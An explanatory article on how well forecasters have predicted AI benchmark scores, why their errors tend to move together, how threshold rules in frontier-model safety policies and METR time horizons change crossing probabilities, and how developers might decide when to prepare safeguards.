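A forecaster who predicts scores on five benchmarks has much the same problem as one who predicts results on 100 items. If the errors are unrelated, some forecasts will be too high and others too low, but if they all come from one misjudgment about how fast AI is improving, the forecasts will miss in the same direction. Several groups have published benchmark forecasts and later compared them with the results, so we can check which pattern occurred.

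Nearly all of these forecasters predicted total scores directly, so they gave no probabilities for single items that could be rounded to the most likely result. Their misses are evidence about shared error, but not about the effect of adding up the most likely result on each item.

### The first contests

In 2021 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks on June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. According to *AI forecasting two years in*, the first year's scores fell in the far right tail of the forecasters' distributions. They had expected accuracy on MATH to rise from 7 percent to 52 percent by 2025, but a Google model reached 50.3 percent in 2022. On MMLU they forecast 57 percent for 2022, and the result was 68 percent. The results on the other two benchmarks, which test image and video recognition, were less extreme.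 Forecasts were too low again in a follow-up contest for 2023, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025).

The contest's software may have made the forecasts worse. A participant commenting on *AI forecasting one year in* pointed out that the software limited how wide a forecast could be, and thought a wider one might have included the MMLU result but very probably not the MATH result. Such a limit narrows every forecaster's range, but it doesn't explain why the scores came out above those ranges.

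A larger tournament in 2022 asked 169 experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) about threats to humanity. Of its 172 questions, 38 have resolved, including four about AI progress. In all four, AI did better than the forecasters expected. The table lists the probabilities they gave to the actual results, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

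| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3 percent | 21.4 percent |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2 percent | 25 percent |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading) | 20.1 percent | 43.5 percent |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3 percent | 8.6 percent |

If the four outcomes were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 3 in 100,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. If the outcomes were as closely linked as the probabilities allow, the chances would be 2.3 and 8.6 percent, respectively. One mistake about the pace of AI explains the results much better than four separate pieces of bad luck. The mistake was specific to AI, since the same participants expected climate technology to improve faster than it did.

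### Forecasting agents from a release date

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six ways to forecast the best score on a benchmark. Each starts from either a model's training compute or its release date. Two methods predict the score directly from that input by fitting an S-shaped curve. The other four first forecast a single measure of general capability with a straight line, then convert it into a score with an S-shaped curve.

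Two of those four use PC-1, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that best summarizes the differences between models. The other two use a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two models' answers.

Pimpale and colleagues back-tested the methods using 38 models and six benchmarks. They fitted each method to older models and tested it on newer ones, and did this three times. The table gives the typical error, in percentage points, for the best models of their time.

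| Step in between | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date predicted scores best when combined with a capability measure. Pimpale and colleagues chose Elo for their real forecasts because almost every leading model has an Elo rating, while many lack some of the benchmark scores needed to calculate PC-1.

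A separate test used each model's actual Elo rating instead of a forecast one, and the typical error was still 8 points. The comparison with 9.5 is rough because that test covered all models rather than only the best, but it suggests that most of the error came from the individual benchmarks. The error shared across benchmarks would probably be larger in a forecast a year or more ahead than in the back-test, where some windows were only two months long.

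The paper forecast that in January 2026 agents would solve 54 percent of SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation and 87 percent with high elicitation (its introduction gives 55 and 85). Elicitation is the effort that goes into the tools, prompts and scaffold around a model. The low forecast assumes one simple scaffold, and the high one uses the best published results. The difference was already large when the paper was written, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 percent with the paper's scaffold and 62 percent with the best public one.

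The best reported score at the end of 2025 was 80.9 percent, so the high forecast was 6 points too high. On Cybench, a set of tasks from hacking competitions, Pimpale and colleagues forecast 66 percent with high elicitation, and the best score was 82 percent. On RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems, they forecast 0.73, where 1 is the level of a human expert. The best score was 1.13, although the forecast assumed little elicitation. An error in forecasting the one capability measure that all three forecasts relied on would have pushed them the same way, but the first was too high and the other two were too low.

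The forecasters also published ranges for the dates on which agents would cross certain thresholds. For a score of 1 on RE-Bench, the central estimate was December 2026 and the 95 percent range ran from August 2025 to May 2033. Agents crossed it by the end of 2025, about a year before the central estimate but inside the range. The date was likely to fall within a range of almost eight years, though that width fairly reflected how little data there was.

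### The 2025 survey

From November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, ran a survey with 421 respondents and 11 questions, five of them about benchmark scores at the end of 2025. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025) describes the survey, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results. The table shows them beside the agent forecasts. All scores except those on RE-Bench are percentages, and the last column gives the share of respondents' 80 percent ranges that contained the result.

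| Benchmark | Survey median | Pimpale and colleagues | Result | Ranges containing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 | 87 percent |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88 | 87 | 80.9 | 87 percent |
| Cybench | 62 | 66 | 82 | 70 percent |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60 | | 72.6 | 86 percent |
| FrontierMath | 40 | | 40.7 | 77 percent |

Four of the five medians were too low, but two of those were nearly exact. If each forecast were equally likely to be too high or too low, at least four of the five would miss in the same direction 38 percent of the time. The survey is therefore weak evidence that forecasters underestimate benchmark scores in general.

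The first two columns of forecasts come from a crowd of people and a formula fitted to past scores. Both forecast 87 or 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified, which was too high, so anyone who took their agreement as confirmation would have been misled. Both were far too low on Cybench. Forecasts that agree can therefore share an error on one benchmark, even if both err in the opposite direction on another.

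Epoch AI suggests some reasons. Several respondents thought AI companies would avoid reporting high Cybench scores, because these would draw attention to the risk of cyberattacks. On SWE-bench Verified, some expected progress to continue until the benchmark was nearly saturated. In Epoch AI's own runs, 87 percent of the problems had been solved by at least one model, close to the forecast, but no single model solved that many.

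The FrontierMath forecast looks better than it was. OpenAI announced its model o3 while the survey was open, and the highest known score jumped from 2 to about 24 percent. The median forecast was around 30 percent below the final result among people who responded before the announcement and around 10 percent above it among those who responded after, so the overall median was close only because it mixed the two groups. The final score also came from the original problems, many of which had faulty answer keys. GPT-5.2, released that December, scores 67 percent on the corrected version, so the same forecast of 40 percent would have been much too low.

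Across the five benchmarks, 557 of 684 ranges (81 percent) contained the result, almost exactly as many as 80 percent ranges should. This is encouraging, but the ranges were tested against only five results. All 130 ranges for Cybench were tested against the same score, and a higher score could have made many more of them miss at once. Epoch AI also raised the OSWorld result from 66.3 to 72.6 after publication, and the 81 percent figure may still use the older number.

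The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, far below the actual $30.4 billion. Only 58 percent of respondents' 80 percent ranges contained the result. One cause was that the survey gave every respondent a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Even from that figure, the doubling or tripling that many respondents expected would have given at most about $19 billion. On the last question, about the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's most important problem, the median forecast was 2 percent and the result was about 0.6 percent.

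The remaining four questions asked for the probability that OpenAI would raise its official risk level in a given area. These probabilities can be added up like item forecasts. The medians were 60 percent for cybersecurity, 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and 65 percent for model autonomy. OpenAI raised the level in all three areas and dropped the fourth area, persuasion. The most-likely count for the three is 2 and the expected total is 1.55, so the count came closer to the actual 3. Three related events are too few to show which method is better. The medians imply a 12 percent chance of all three if the events were independent, and up to 30 percent if they tended to happen together.

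### Forecasts that were too high

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third in the 2025 survey. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra reports having overestimated progress on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath, while forecasting revenue of only about $17 billion. Cotra's benchmark errors were therefore mostly in the same direction, opposite to the errors in Steinhardt's contest. A median over hundreds of people hides such errors because the optimists' errors offset the pessimists'. A single forecaster should expect their errors to lean in one direction more than the survey's medians suggest.

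The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was about 65 percent as fast as predicted. They later revised this to about 75 percent, using data up to July 2026. The scenario predicted a score of 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5 percent. Revenue was again the exception, as OpenAI's was about $20 billion and the forecast was $18 billion.

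*2025 in AI predictions* (2025) found that public predictions about 2025 were also mostly too optimistic. One was that a model would score 75 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, by the end of the year, but the best score was about 37 percent. People who expect dramatic progress are more likely to make predictions that others notice, so this sample is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

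An older set of questions is less open to that objection. In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from the forecasting site Metaculus, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters tended to predict faster progress. That analysis came just before the large surprises on MATH and MMLU.

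### Results for 2026 so far

Forecasts for 2026 have mostly been too low. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts and superforecasters to forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert forecast 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than forecast.

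The size of that surprise partly reflects how small the test was. A reader noted in a comment on the post that it had 15 problems. Each of the four best earlier models had solved one, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five. A model with a 14 percent chance of solving each problem, independently of the others, would solve five or more about 5 percent of the time. Luck could explain some of the miss, though probably not most of it.

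In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the 80 percent time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. This is the length of software task, in human expert working time, at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. The best model had a horizon of 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

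The writer Benjamin Todd had joined the same panel in August 2025 and scored those forecasts in October 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, counts five forecasts, of which three were inside the stated ranges or on track to be, and two were much too low. The two misses were both on benchmarks:

| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Todd | Result so far |
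|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32 percent | 94 percent by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 23 percent | 53 percent by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80 percent time horizon | 6 hours (range about 5 to 9) | on track |
| Revenue of leading AI companies | $225 billion | possibly too high, but inside the range |

The fifth forecast was about the share of work tasks that people do with AI. Todd's figure for LiveCodeBench Pro is higher than the Forecasting Research Institute's 33 percent, but both are well above the forecast.

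The 62-point miss on FrontierMath overstates how far Todd underestimated AI ability, because the 94 percent score is on the corrected problems. Todd's forecast would still have been too low for the original problems, on which GPT-5.5 Pro scored 52 percent in April.

Todd traces the errors to two causes, both of which would affect many benchmarks at once. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also treated equal percentage-point gains as equally big steps, although going from 2 to 4 percent is about as big a step as going from 10 to 20. These two steps are also nearly equal in the Rasch model, because both roughly double the odds of success.

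After a year of forecasting benchmark scores too high, Cotra began forecasting too low. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that METR's 50 percent time horizon would reach 24 hours by December, with a middle range of 15 to about 40 hours, roughly even on both sides as a ratio. Within weeks, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra called the software forecasts much too conservative. Cotra also expected a score of about 80 percent on FrontierMath, which was too low but far closer than Todd's forecast from five months earlier.

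Cotra made ten further forecasts about tasks, five at about 80 percent and five at about 20 percent. The expected total is 5, with four successes among the likely tasks and one among the unlikely ones. Adding up the most likely result for each task also gives 5, because it counts all the likely tasks as successes and all the unlikely ones as failures. By mid-August, according to Planned Obsolescence (2026), AI had clearly done two of the ten, playing Pokémon about as well as a child and solving the hardest problem of the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad. It had probably also made a simple visual novel, and a fourth forecast, about publishable mathematics, was ambiguous. Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30 to 50 percent faster than expected overall, with mathematics far ahead of schedule and video and organising events roughly on schedule.

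Many of the 2026 misses are less independent than they look, because Cotra, Todd and the panel all forecast a time horizon that METR measures. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, collected 71 quantitative results used to track AI progress and found that 52 came from METR's programme. When METR revised its test, the scale changed. Across the seven models with results on both versions, a doubling of the time horizon on the old version corresponded to a 2.3-fold rise on the new one. A forecaster who extended the old trend could therefore predict too short a time horizon on the new version without misjudging any model.

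A forecasting question can also go unscored because its benchmark changed. In Metaculus' *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks*, 143 forecasters predicted top scores before September 2026. Three of the four parts resolved, at 91 for the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2, 87.4 for OSWorld Verified and 81.9 for the Vals Index. Metaculus annulled the fourth, on FrontierMath Tier 4, after Epoch AI revised its problems in June. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announced AI Digest's 2026 survey in January. The survey covers the whole year and has no results yet.

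### Shifting a forecast or widening it

Forecasts in the same group often erred in the same direction, but the direction was not stable enough to correct for in advance. Raising every forecast after the surprises of 2022 would have improved the 2025 forecasts for Cybench and OSWorld but worsened the one for SWE-bench Verified. Leaving the forecasts alone after 2025, when the medians were roughly right, would have led to the low forecasts of 2026.

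The 2025 survey's four percentage forecasts can be roughly converted to the ability scale of the Rasch model by treating all items within a benchmark as equally hard. On that scale, the median forecasts were too low by 1.03 units on Cybench, 0.57 on OSWorld and 0.03 on FrontierMath, and too high by 0.55 on SWE-bench Verified. On average they were 0.27 units too low, with a standard error of 0.34, so the results are quite compatible with no general bias. The typical miss, ignoring its sign, was about 0.65 units.

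For a threshold on a single benchmark, the second number matters more, because misjudging either AI progress as a whole or progress on that benchmark alone makes the forecasts for many of its items wrong in the same direction. Suppose a benchmark has 100 items, the model has a 50 percent chance of answering each correctly, and the threshold is 60. If the items are independent, the probability of crossing the threshold is 3 percent. Allowing for a typical error of 0.65 units in the forecast of ability raises it to nearly 30 percent.

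## How the threshold rule changes the forecast

A forecaster with good forecasts for each item and a sensible allowance for shared error still needs to know the rule for deciding whether the model has crossed the threshold. Suppose a future model has a 40 percent chance of solving each of five tasks. The expected total is 2, but the most likely result on each task is failure. Someone who adds up the most likely results will therefore get zero and predict that the model misses every threshold, even a threshold of one.

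The table gives the percent chance of reaching each threshold under three assumptions. In one, the tasks are independent. In another, the model is equally likely to be strong, with a 70 percent chance of solving each task, or weak, with a 10 percent chance. In the third, the model solves either all five tasks or none.

| Tasks the rule requires | Independent | Strong or weak model | All or none |
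|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 92 | 70 | 40 |
| At least two | 66 | 53 | 40 |
| At least three | 32 | 42 | 40 |
| At least four | 9 | 26 | 40 |
| All five | 1 | 8 | 40 |

As on larger benchmarks, correlation makes low thresholds harder to reach and high ones easier, while the average stays at 2. With a threshold of 3, the chance is highest in the middle column, so increasing correlation can first raise the probability and then lower it.

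Wrongly assuming that task results are independent is most dangerous when a rule requires success on every task. The forecaster would put the chance of crossing the threshold at 1 percent and probably stop worrying, when it could easily be 8 percent or more.

### Rules in a recent system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, contains several rules of this kind, which Anthropic calls benchmarks of notable capability. Passing one is a warning sign but doesn't settle whether the model is dangerous. The table shows four of the biology tests and Mythos 5.1's results.

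| Test | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Score above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | At least the average expert's score, 0.221 | 0.58 |
| Evading DNA screening, 10 pathogens | All 5 criteria for all 10 pathogens, by at least one method | All 5 criteria for 1 pathogen |
| Modelling and designing RNA sequences, 8 attempts | Mean above the 75th percentile of human participants | Passed |

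The model passed the first virology task by 0.01 and got more than twice the required score on the image questions. A yes-or-no verdict counts both as passes, although a slightly different run might have reversed the first result.

The DNA test also has a higher level of concern, which requires success on all ten pathogens by every method. Suppose there were three methods and a forecaster gave a future model a 90 percent chance of success on each pathogen by each method. All 30 chances are above one half, so a forecaster who counted every likely success as a success would predict that the model will reach the higher level. If the 30 results are independent, the chance of succeeding on all ten pathogens by a given method is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent. The model then has a 72 percent chance of reaching the lower level and a 4 percent chance of reaching the higher one. If the model can only succeed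 on all 30 or fail on all 30, both chances are 90 percent.

The forecast in this example also depends on which results are linked. If results for different pathogens were perfectly linked within each method but the methods were independent, the probability of reaching the lower level would be 99.9 percent. Linking the methods as well lowers it to 90 percent, because the model no longer has three separate chances.

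A rule also has to specify how to combine repeated attempts. For the RNA test, Anthropic compared the mean score of Mythos 5.1's eight attempts with the scores of 57 people, and set a second, higher bar at the best human score. The model passed the lower bar. On the part of the test about predicting measurements, one of the eight attempts beat the best human, so a rule based on the best attempt would have put the model over the higher bar there.

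The choice can matter even more when a benchmark has many items. In February 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 narrowly missed the SWE-bench Verified threshold, which was an average of 22.5 problems solved out of 45 over ten trials. A model with a 30 percent chance of solving each problem on each trial would average 13.5. If the rule instead counted every problem solved in at least one of the ten trials, the expected total would be about 44. If it counted only problems solved in more than half of the trials, the expected total would be about 2. With the threshold still at 22.5, the model would almost certainly cross it under the at-least-once rule and almost certainly miss it under the other two.

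Two groups can also set different thresholds on the same test. Pimpale and colleagues forecast when agents would score 1 on the machine learning benchmark RE-Bench. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, treated the benchmark as saturated at 1.5, which they judged to be about the level of the best human. The top score at the end of 2025 was 1.13, above the first threshold but well below the second.

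Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast of superhuman programming, since replaced by a newer model, also had an all-or-nothing rule. After saturating RE-Bench, AI systems had to cross all of a series of gaps, such as handling large codebases and working without feedback. In their simulation, they drew the sizes of the gaps with a positive correlation, because if one skill proves hard, the others probably will too. This makes it more likely that AI crosses all the gaps quickly, and also that it takes a very long time.

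### Thresholds that rest on judgement

None of the biology rules in the table determines by itself which safeguards a model needs. Anthropic considers the automated tests necessary but not sufficient, and combines them with the judgement of experts who try to use the model for harm. It concluded that Mythos 5.1 might be able to help people with basic training make known weapons, but could not replace the rare specialists needed to develop new ones. It based the second conclusion mainly on the model's few original ideas and poor strategic judgement, not on a count of solved items.

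For AI research, Anthropic has moved even further from counting passed test items. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a framework for managing catastrophic risks, a model meets the threshold if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and the doubling is plausibly due in large part to automated research. Anthropic adds that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

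Recent models had already beaten the best human results on many of the older research tasks, so Anthropic did not run those tasks on Mythos 5.1. The most important evidence was its staff's experience working with the model. In the one remaining numerical test, CoBench, a model has to find the causes of real engineering problems that Anthropic's staff solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its researchers would score at least 85 percent. A lower score is therefore evidence against that ability, but a higher one would not prove it.

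Because meeting either condition is enough, correlation between them lowers the chance of crossing this threshold. If the conditions were independent and the model had a 30 percent chance of meeting each, its chance of meeting at least one would be 51 percent. But a model that could replace the whole research staff would very probably speed up progress too. If it always did, the first condition would add nothing to the chance of crossing the threshold, which would be 30 percent.

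The second condition has already produced a close call. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI was boosting its research less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two, and it considered a higher true figure plausible. METR, which had access to that version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

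METR also made its own estimate from a capability index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had improved at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. If we treat that range as a rough probability distribution, there is about a 40 percent chance that the true rate had at least doubled. Reporting only the more likely answer, "less than two," treats that chance as zero.

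Even the 40 percent is uncertain. Bot Mutiny gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different analysis methods, and 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. The rule also requires a judgement about how much of the speed-up comes from AI, which METR guessed was about 80 percent. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's staff found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the early warning threshold.

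A forecaster can still give a probability for a threshold like this, but it has to account for how experts will judge the model as well as what the model can do. Experts can disagree widely. According to Anthropic, of three chemistry experts who tested Mythos 5.1, two rated its help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it zero out of four. A rule based on the median rating can give a different answer from a rule that any single expert can trigger, and adding experts to the panel makes the single-expert rule easier to trigger.

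### METR's time horizon

Several of the 2026 forecasts tried to predict METR's time horizons, which are a different kind of threshold. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the 50 percent version. Time horizons are measured by the time a human expert needs for a task, not the time the model spends on it.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates a model's time horizon. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, usually by paying skilled people to attempt it, and has the model try each task six times. It then fits an S-shaped curve that relates the model's chance of success to the task's length. The time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50 percent. This method is close to an item response model, but it uses human time as the measure of difficulty instead of estimating difficulty from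 other models' results.

Task length is only a rough guide to which tasks a model will solve, so a horizon of two hours doesn't cleanly separate the tasks a model can do from those it can't. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

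Suppose a model has a 50 percent time horizon of 2 hours, and its odds of success fall by 45 percent each time the length of the task doubles. Its chance of success is then 65 percent on a 1-hour task and 23 percent on an 8-hour task. On a benchmark of ten 1-hour tasks and thirty 8-hour tasks, counting tasks shorter than the horizon as successes and longer ones as failures predicts 10 successes, but the expected total is about 13. More than half of those expected successes come from the 8-hour tasks. The model's 80 percent time horizon is only about 24 minutes, so a rule based on a time horizon has to include the required success rate.

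METR's estimates have risen quickly and become less precise. In November 2025, METR put GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. In early 2026, it put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent range of 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Planned Obsolescence. The range widened because the model could do most of METR's tasks, few of which were very long. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

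Based on its central estimate, Claude Opus 4.6 would not have triggered a rule that applied at 16 hours. But if we again treat the range as a rough probability distribution, there is a little over a one-third chance that the true value was above 16 hours.

Errors in the human times affect all models. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026) on the forum LessWrong, calculates that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The estimate for Opus 4.6 could then be 5 hours or 28. But the horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. Forecasts of how fast horizons are growing are therefore more reliable than forecasts of when a model will cross a fixed number of hours.

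The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who extrapolated from the pace of the first increase would have expected the second too soon.

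METR released a new version of the measure in November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The same models did much better at programming, so a single time horizon can hide a large difference in performance between kinds of work.

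### When to prepare

A developer has to decide when to start building safeguards, and the right moment may come long before a model is likely to cross the threshold. Suppose that preparing for a crossing that doesn't happen costs F, the cost of a false alarm. Failing to prepare for one that does happen costs M, the cost of a miss. If the crossing probability is p, the expected cost of preparing is (1 − p)F and the expected cost of waiting is pM. Preparing is cheaper if

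p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the developer should prepare when the probability of crossing the threshold is above one half. Counting likely outcomes implicitly uses this cut-off. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 10 percent, and if it is 99 times as bad, the cut-off is 1 percent.

This can turn a forecasting error into a wrong decision. In the earlier benchmark with 100 items and a threshold of 60, the crossing probability was 27 percent when results depended on a shared ability and 5 percent when the forecaster wrongly treated the items as independent. Suppose preparing for a crossing that doesn't happen costs $1 million, and failing to prepare for one that does costs $9 million. At 27 percent, waiting has an expected cost of $2.4 million and preparing $0.7 million, so the developer should prepare. At 5 percent, waiting has an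 expected cost of $0.45 million and preparing $0.95 million. The forecaster who assumed independence would therefore advise waiting, as would one who counted 40 likely successes, below the threshold of 60.

The formula applies when preparation prevents all the harm of a miss. If it prevents only half, the developer should replace M with M ÷ 2, and the cut-off in the example rises from 10 to 18 percent. Waiting can be sensible if a decisive test result is due next week and the safeguards would take only a few days to install. If the safeguards take six months, the forecast has to cover at least the next six months.

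False alarms do harm by restricting legitimate use. Anthropic chose what it called a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters and acknowledged that they would block some harmless requests. It also restricted more kinds of biology research than it had for weaker models, even though it judged that the model had not reached the higher biological threshold. In both cases, the company acted without first concluding that the model had crossed the threshold, which the formula can justify if a miss would be much worse than a false alarm.

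A safety margin applies the same reasoning to a score. Instead of waiting for the forecast to reach the threshold, the developer prepares when it reaches a lower line:

action line = threshold − z × standard deviation of the forecast error

For a bell-shaped error, z is 1.28 for a 10 percent cut-off and 2.33 for a 1 percent cut-off. With a threshold of 60 percent, a standard deviation of 7.5 points and a cut-off of 10 percent, the developer should prepare once the forecast score reaches about 50. If the standard deviation doubles to 15 points, the developer should prepare at about 41. A five-point margin chosen because it sounds cautious could therefore be far too small.

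Lowering the threshold by a margin and applying a 10 percent cut-off to the crossing probability are two ways of taking the same precaution. A forecaster who does both counts the harm of a missed crossing twice.

It is hard to know how uncertain the forecast is. An early version of Anthropic's policy called for a safety buffer of a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer, because it could not confidently predict that far ahead with its methods. It had relied instead on observation and rough predictions, and said that quantitative predictions might become necessary.

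By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it increasingly hard to rule out that its models had crossed its AI research threshold, and it thought the necessary assessments were more subjective than it would like. It therefore committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. This is sensible when the extra work is small compared with the harm of missing a model that has crossed.

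### When the test is a poor guide

Calculating a 27 percent chance of crossing the threshold may seem pointless if the test doesn't measure the capability that matters, and there are good reasons for this objection. Anthropic plans to drop the DNA screening test because it doubts that the scores show whether the designs would work in practice. Mythos 5.1 scored far above the average expert on virology questions, but biologists who worked with it found errors that only a specialist would notice. METR also tested the model and found it especially strong on tasks with clear and frequent feedback, and weaker on work that required judgement.

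If a rule applies to the score itself, the objection doesn't affect the forecast, because the developer still has to know whether the rule will apply. If the score is only a sign of a capability, the forecaster needs two more numbers, the chance that the model has the capability if it crosses and the chance that it has it anyway if it doesn't:

chance of capability = p × (chance if it crosses) + (1 − p) × (chance if it doesn't)

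Suppose a model has a 50 percent chance of having the capability if it crosses the threshold and a 10 percent chance if it doesn't. The overall chance that it has the capability is then 21 percent using the correct crossing probability of 27 percent, but 12 percent using the mistaken 5 percent, so the score forecast matters. With a worse test, the two chances might be 25 and 20 percent. The overall chance would then be 21 percent with the correct crossing probability and 20 percent with the mistaken one, and the developer would learn far more from a better test than from a better forecast of this one.
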